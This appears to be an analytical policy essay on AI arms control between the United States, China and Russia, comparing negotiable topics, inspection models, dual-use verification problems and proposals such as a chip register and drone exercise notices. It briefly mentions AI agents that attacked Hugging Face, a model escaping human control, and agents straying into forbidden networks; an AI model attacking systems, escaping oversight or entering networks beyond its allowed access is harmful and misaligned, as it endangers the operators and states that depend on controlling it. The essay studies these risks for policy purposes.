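Supporters of a slowdown see recent progress as an opportunity. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face this year gave everyone a real case to study. Choussat and Khoja expect mass unemployment or terrorism to create similar political pressure in both countries. Better AI might also help inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that examines a rival's code and reports only whether it complies, so that no foreign official sees its secrets.

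Barnett thinks the opportunity is shrinking, because better training methods, the spread of chips and the release of dangerous models would all make limits harder to enforce. He thinks governments' refusal to accept inspections can be reversed, but that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to undo. Amodei says progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, its threshold could be obsolete by the time anyone signs it.

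Barnett has the stronger case on verification, since inspectors cannot recover years of missing sales records. The supporters are more convincing on political will, because fear can change a government's position within weeks. The United States and China could therefore start with a confidential register of new AI chips and large data centres. The register would not limit research, but each government would have to trust the other with partial information about its computing power.

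## What makes a topic negotiable: the cases compared

A negotiator can ask the same four questions about problems as different as counting AI chips and steering a naval drone past a destroyer. The table gives the answers for eight topics, and its last column shows the result by early December 2026.

| Topic | What do both sides fear? | What would each give up? | Could each see the other cheat? | Who must take part? | Result so far |
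|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for drones at sea and in the air | A collision that someone takes for an attack | Some freedom to harass and to keep rivals guessing | Yes for steering and distance, no for software | Any two armed forces that meet | No agreement; older rules mostly cover crewed craft |
| A channel for AI incidents | An accident that looks like sabotage | Some secrecy and pride | Sometimes, if the victim finds the intrusion first | The US, China and their AI companies | Agreed in September; no sign yet that it has opened |
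| Human control over nuclear use | A launch that no leader ordered | Almost nothing at present | No | All three | A US-China sentence from 2024; nothing comparable from Russia |
| Sharing safety techniques | A dangerous failure of the other's system | Possibly part of a technical lead | Partly; each can test what it receives, not what the other holds back | The US, China and their AI companies | An American plan to compare tests; unofficial dialogues |
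| State hacking with AI | An intrusion into nuclear command | Intelligence and a wartime option | Rarely, and often late | All three | The 2015 promise on trade secrets failed; nothing on AI |
| Keeping capabilities from terrorists and criminals | A deliberate epidemic; hacking much less | Influence from open models; for Russia, useful criminals | Yes for DNA orders and open models | The US and China for models, Russia for ransomware | Similar statements, no joint measure |
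| Autonomous weapons | Little that outweighs their usefulness | Weapons that still work under jamming | No | All three and other arms makers | Talks until 2028 without a mandate for a treaty |
| Limits on frontier AI | Loss of control, though leaders disagree about how likely it is | A lead, or the chance to catch up | Large data centres yes, small ones and research no | The US and China first, later anyone with enough chips | Nothing |

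The answers do not predict the results very well. Rules for drones at sea do well in most columns but have produced nothing, while human control over nuclear weapons does badly on cheating but has produced the firmest text. One reason is that governments have hardly tried some of the easier topics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce it, and that each will hold out for the best terms it can get. The first four columns therefore show which agreements could last if leaders wanted them, but not whether leaders do want them.

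### What separates the easier topics from the harder ones

Any two of these cases differ in many ways at once, so the best evidence comes from pairs that are otherwise alike.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement and the later US-China rules cover similar manoeuvres at sea. Dangerous encounters became rarer after the US-Soviet agreement but continued after the US-China rules, mainly because China found such encounters useful. Both sides need to fear the same event. American and Chinese officials both talk about controlling AI, but an American official may be thinking of a model escaping human control, and a Chinese security official of political rumours.

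Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that no such common ground exists. He thinks China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable, so meaningful arms control with them is impossible. This is a serious argument against agreements meant to freeze the balance of power, but a much weaker one against a rule that prevents ships from colliding, which a government can want whatever it thinks of the American order. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once. Some supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wanted disarmament, others wanted stability, and others wanted an advantage over the other side.

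How much useful capability each side would lose probably matters most. Human control over nuclear weapons and over battlefield drones is nearly impossible to verify in either case, and the same governments discuss both. The United States and China accepted human control over nuclear weapons in one sentence, while the talks on drones have lasted since 2014. The difference is that only the requirement for drones would take away a weapon that armed forces want. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review two earlier lists of factors, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, and report that both put a weapon's effectiveness first.

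Each side must also be able to see when the other cheats, or the rule must be worth keeping even if the other side cheats. Russia kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START, and the other side's satellites can detect a launch that isn't announced. China promised to stop stealing trade secrets for its companies but had probably resumed within two years, and that kind of theft looks the same as theft for an air force.

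A country has some reason to follow drone rules even if its rivals don't, because a navy that programs its drones to stay clear of ships protects its own sailors too. However, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." But Morrow studied the laws of war, many of which put an army that follows them at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A rule that protects whoever follows it is less likely to collapse in this way.

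A narrow subject also helps. The same Geneva forum, where every member has a veto, banned blinding lasers in 1995 but has never fully defined an autonomous weapon. Lamberth and Scharre think that simple rules, such as "no gas", last best in wartime because each side knows what to expect from the other. A rule of "no AI" would be just as short, but nobody could say what it covered. A narrow rule can, however, be written around the wrong feature. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so the ban did not cover the chlorine that German troops released from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

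The number of necessary parties matters less than it might seem. Two governments could agree on launch notices far more easily than 128 can agree on autonomous weapons, but the 2015 cyber agreement also had only two parties. For AI, two governments may not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a point made by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI. A government can promise to report an AI accident only if the company that caused it will tell the government.

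A working channel is the weakest criterion of the six, because it is more often a product of successful talks than a condition for them. Russian officials warned the United States about the Oreshnik missile through staff whose job was to pass on such messages. China did not answer the American defence secretary's call about the Chinese balloon, although a telephone link existed. A duty to answer therefore matters more than the link itself, and governments that badly want an agreement can usually create that duty.

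Lamberth and Scharre's conditions overlap with these and fall into two groups. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", while feasibility covers clarity, the ability to comply, verification and the number of countries needed. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but governments have come much closer to giving up chemical weapons because they have less military value. AI does badly on perceived horribleness because software leaves no distinctive wound for campaigners to photograph, so the case for restraint has to depend mostly on the danger of an unwanted war.

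AI makes one of these conditions, the ability to comply, much more important. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An AI agent that entered a forbidden network by mistake could end an agreement in the same way. Any rule about where agents may go therefore needs a second rule on how quickly their owner must admit a breach.

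### How much openness a deal needs

Usefulness and visibility are connected, because the more a government would gain by cheating, the more closely its rival must watch it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this. Their starting point is that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, since a state could always let inspectors in. The difficulty is that inspectors also learn things that would help their own country in a war. An agreement that relies on inspection is possible only if

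**detection needed to deter cheating ≤ detection that is still safe for the inspected state**

As an invented example, suppose that a secret weapons programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in a year, that success would be worth 100 points to the cheater, and that the cheater loses 2 points by trying. The expected gain is (0.2 × 100) − 2 = 18 points. Suppose also that the other side can offer at most 30 points for good behaviour, which the cheater loses if the breach is exposed. To deter cheating, the chance of exposure must be at least 18 ÷ 30, or 60 per cent.

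In the model, a successful programme is detected because everyone can see the new weapon. This provides 20 of the 60 percentage points. Inspectors must supply the other 40 by detecting 50 per cent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded.

The other side of the inequality depends on what else the inspectors see. Say that the rival's satellites alone would catch 20 per cent of breaches, and that each further 10 points of detection requires access that reveals secrets. The inspecting country will respect the deal as long as those secrets are worth less to it in a conflict than the deal itself, which is worth 12 points. (This simplifies Coe and Vaynman's second condition, which also counts what the inspected state could gain by throwing the inspectors out.)

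| Secrets revealed by each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 2 points | 50% | 80% | Yes, anywhere from 50% to 80% |
| Worth 6 points | 50% | 40% | No |

A topic can leave the second row in three ways, and the Cold War offers examples of two. First, better satellites can remove the need for inspectors. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the 1972 agreements. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to improved satellite surveillance. Second, negotiators can find a form of inspection that reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of medium-range missile sites, then realised that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor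 checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

The remaining way is to choose a topic where cheating would bring little benefit. If success were worth 10 points instead of 100, the expected gain would be 2 − 2 = 0, so a country would gain nothing by cheating even if nobody ever found out. The promise on human control over nuclear weapons is roughly in this position. But the value of cheating can change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. A working US missile shield could therefore weaken a promise about software, even if the promise does not mention missile defence.

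Limits on frontier AI look less negotiable in this model than nuclear limits did. A government that secretly trained a powerful model would not have to show it to anyone, so its success might not reveal the breach. In the example, inspectors alone would then have to supply the full 60 per cent. They would also read the code of a country's most valuable companies, which puts the proposal for resident inspectors in the second row. A confidential register of chips is much less intrusive, but it also detects less.

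A state may refuse inspection to protect its security rather than to hide a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. He feared that inspectors would help American efforts to overthrow him, and he had some reason to, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A Chinese refusal to open a data centre would likewise be poor evidence of what was running inside.

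### When military and civilian uses look alike

Inspectors have a harder job when they can't tell a weapon from an ordinary product. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they will see more things unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

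| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: deals relied on spying or on tightly limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: states accepted close inspection, which revealed little about their other forces | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: the "dead zone" |

Five of the 24 technologies studied fall into the dead zone, and states have reached hardly any agreements on them. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, for example, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. American negotiators could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle would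 not be used to attack satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain the 1964 failure differently from Coe and Vaynman. American satellites had found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different. Both changes probably helped. The difference between the two explanations matters for AI because even a sharper satellite photograph would not show what a data centre's chips are doing.

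They conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", since military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be everywhere. They infer this from their theory, and it goes beyond what they tested. Their 24 technologies exclude those that only enhance other weapons, such as electricity, partly because including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was. AI often enhances other weapons too. The inference is still plausible, and it is consistent with the trouble negotiators have had in Geneva.

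They advise managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A government can measure how close a drone comes to a destroyer even if it cannot verify the drone's software. They acknowledge the drawback that a government learns of a violation only after the damage is done. That is tolerable for a near miss at sea but much less so for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, so tests before release remain worth discussing despite the difficulty.

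### Why experts rank the topics differently

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, writing for CNAS, call military AI "the most tractable issue" between the United States and China because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. They consider the misuse of AI harder to negotiate. They say the same of commercial questions, because companies compete so fiercely, and of AI's effects on society, because the two political systems differ so much.

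Xiao has almost the opposite list. Xiao puts misuse by terrorists and criminals first, followed by malfunctions of advanced models. Effects on society, such as harm to children and job losses, may be the "least politically sensitive" topic and the easiest on which to show goodwill. Xiao would also set up named contact points in each government before attempting a hotline.

No Russian list is quite comparable. The nearest equivalent is the government's June 2026 paper on military AI, but it is an official position and favours subjects on which Russia would give up nothing.

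The lists differ partly because Stokes and Remler look for the strongest common interest, while Xiao looks for work that agencies could begin with little political trouble. Two governments might easily exchange advice on children's use of chatbots, for example, without being any safer in a crisis.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests another reason. They expect openness to do more harm to a state that keeps more secrets, especially at military sites. The Chinese armed forces publish little about their AI, so a Chinese expert has good reason to prefer topics that involve police, companies and scientists. The United States has already published principles for military AI, which Stokes and Remler consider an advantage for American diplomats. They also believe that American forces are ahead in using AI in combat, which makes it easier to recommend talks on that subject.

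Both lists rank subjects that are too broad. "Military AI" includes a minimum distance between drones and ships, which is a good candidate for negotiation, and autonomous weapons in general, which are a very poor one. "Misuse" includes both the screening of DNA orders and what happens to every open model. Ranking individual measures makes more sense.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, offers eight of them in a reply to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University:

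1. a shared classification of failures and incidents
2. agreed definitions of dangerous military actions that involve AI
3. an exchange of testing principles and procedures, without code
4. notice of exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms
5. standard procedures for getting in touch when a system does something unintended
6. protection of official channels against faked voices and messages
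7. a human decision before any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters
8. a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command

The sixth measure looks best by these criteria, although it attracts little attention. Both presidents would fear a convincing fake call from the other during a crisis. Neither gives up much by promising not to make one, and agreed codes would protect each side even if the other broke its promise. The first two measures are easy but only prepare for others. States would give up little in peacetime under the seventh if it exempts guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but a rival could not verify it. The eighth is the most valuable and would be the hardest to enforce, since a victim might never learn whether an intruder had used AI.

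Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the same dialogue, would add advance notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations, but expects technical agreements to stay fragile without political trust. Sisson argues that cooperation depends on the two governments first agreeing on how to rank the risks, and considers three imperfect methods. Multiplying the probability of each crisis by its seriousness is common, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Counting possible scenarios leaves out those that nobody has imagined, and starting with the most mature technology requires predicting which will be ready first. Sisson thinks the governments should act despite these flaws.

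### Two countries or three

During the Cold War, two governments could settle most questions of nuclear arms control between themselves, which Lamberth and Scharre count as a major advantage. With three governments, each wants to know how a deal with one rival would affect its position against the other. *Navigating Multipolarity*, by van der Horst and Niu, illustrates the problem with a proposed bargain in which the United States and Russia would cut their warheads while China froze its own. Neither the United States nor Russia is likely to consider a freeze enough, and China insists that they reduce first. Russia also no longer wants to keep nuclear talks separate from Ukraine and NATO. The five permanent members of the Security Council have met on nuclear questions since 2007, and van der Horst and Niu credit them with a glossary and a joint statement.

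The United States and China can settle several AI topics without Russia. These include the incident channel, comparisons of tests for leading models, a first register of chips, and filters for biological knowledge in open models. Russia has too little of the technology to spoil an early agreement on any of them. Rules for drones require agreement only between the two countries whose forces meet, and the United States could raise them with Russia separately at the reviews of the 1972 agreement.

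Russia has to be part of an agreement when it can cause the harm by itself. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so a promise about nuclear command that leaves it out covers only part of the danger. Its police decide whether many ransomware gangs can keep operating, and its army uses the autonomous weapons that a treaty would restrict. A lasting limit on computing power would also need Russia's participation eventually, because others might hide chips there.

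When a topic requires Russia's participation, three bilateral agreements can sometimes take the place of one trilateral agreement. The United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and China and Russia do the same under a 2009 agreement. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the remaining pair without requiring talks on warhead limits. Each pair could also promise, in nearly identical texts, not to send AI agents into nuclear networks. This would be slower than a single declaration, but a quarrel between two of the countries would leave the other two agreements in place.

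### A new topic: notice of drone exercises

Kahl's fourth measure, advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, is a useful test because no government has yet negotiated it. If 300 small naval drones left a Chinese port at night and headed towards an American carrier group, the carrier's captain would have only minutes to decide whether they were attacking or taking part in a long-planned exercise. Chinese officers would face the same problem with an American swarm, so both sides fear the same event.

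Kahl points out that AI has a "double-distinguishability" problem. Military software may look like civilian software, and even an obviously military drone looks the same whether or not it uses AI. A duty to announce "AI-enabled" exercises would therefore lead to disputes over which exercises qualify. It would be better to base the duty on the number of uncrewed craft, whatever software they use. For example, a government might have to give notice when its armed forces plan to operate more than 50 of them together at sea, outside its territorial waters. A navy could avoid this by sending out two groups of 49, so the total would have to include all the craft it operates in the same area on the same day.

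The notice could be short:

- the dates and the area
- the approximate number of craft, and whether they fly, float or dive
- whether any will carry live weapons
- a duty officer to call if one strays

Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since radar would normally detect a large group of aircraft or surface vessels, though not submerged drones. Neither side would need inspectors or have to reveal how its swarm works. The 1972 agreement already requires the United States and Russia to give advance warnings that cover much of this rule.

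China would give up more than the United States by announcing exercises in advance, even though the concession looks equal. It uses sudden exercises around Taiwan to pressure the island's government, and several days' notice would remove the surprise. China might also object that notifying the United States about waters near Taiwan would give Washington a say in what China considers an internal matter. American commanders, too, sometimes want to move without telling anyone. An agreement would probably have to cover only scheduled exercises and leave out the unannounced ones that worry people most.

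A government can also use a notice to deceive. Until it invaded Ukraine in early 2022, Russia said the forces it had gathered nearby were taking part in exercises. Officers who receive a notice should treat it as only one possible explanation for what they see on radar, and keep checking whether the drones stay inside the stated area. Even with these limits, the measure does well on five of the six criteria. The sixth, the channel, is doubtful, though the military memorandum that Trump and Xi promised in September could provide it.

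### Are easy agreements worth having?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments keep most of their agreements because most agreements require little beyond what governments would have done anyway. They called the amount of change an agreement brings its "depth", and expected deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement because they create more temptation to cheat.

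This is a fair criticism of the promise on human control over nuclear weapons, which did not require anyone to do anything differently. It also applies to the criteria, since preferring topics on which governments lose little will usually favour shallow agreements. But a small change can still prevent an accident. Drivers who agree to keep to the right give up almost nothing and have no reason to cheat, and they would crash without the rule. Rules on distances and signals for drones are partly of this kind. An incident channel would demand more, because a company would have to report an embarrassing failure and an official would have to pass it to a rival within hours. Anyone judging a proposal should ask who would have to act differently under it, and treat ease of agreement as a separate question.

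A second objection is that successful precedents are a selected sample. People remember the Incidents at Sea Agreement because it worked, and forget proposals that were never negotiated. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception among competing states. Including failures such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the 2015 cyber agreement only partly corrects this bias, because governments at least signed those.

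Vaynman and Volpe guard against the problem by examining every technology that fits their definition of a weapon, including those that no agreement covered. Their results support caution about limits on AI. But they did not study hotlines or rules of conduct as a class, so the measures that look most promising for AI have the least systematic evidence behind them. Paired cases help somewhat. The same two superpowers failed to limit missiles in 1964 and succeeded in 1972, so rivalry alone cannot explain the failure. Still, eight topics are a thin basis for six criteria, and some of the criteria may fit partly because they were chosen with the outcomes already known.

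Small agreements also lead to larger ones less reliably than negotiators might hope. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control often builds on earlier success, as when the campaign against landmines prepared the way for a ban on cluster munitions. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. But the maritime talks that the United States and China set up in 1998 did not lead to mutual trust, and the 2015 cyber agreement led to nothing larger before it collapsed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns against the common assumption that negotiations show rivals are becoming more cooperative. A modest deal might even delay a better one, if leaders can announce it and turn to other matters.

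Small agreements seem to help most when they create something a larger agreement needs. The risk reduction centres of 1987 began with routine notices, and their staff and equipment were ready when New START produced thousands more. A register of AI chips would provide a count, which any negotiated limit would require. An incident channel would acquaint officials with their counterparts and create a record of which accidents happen most often. Another joint statement on the responsible use of AI would give the next negotiators very little to use.
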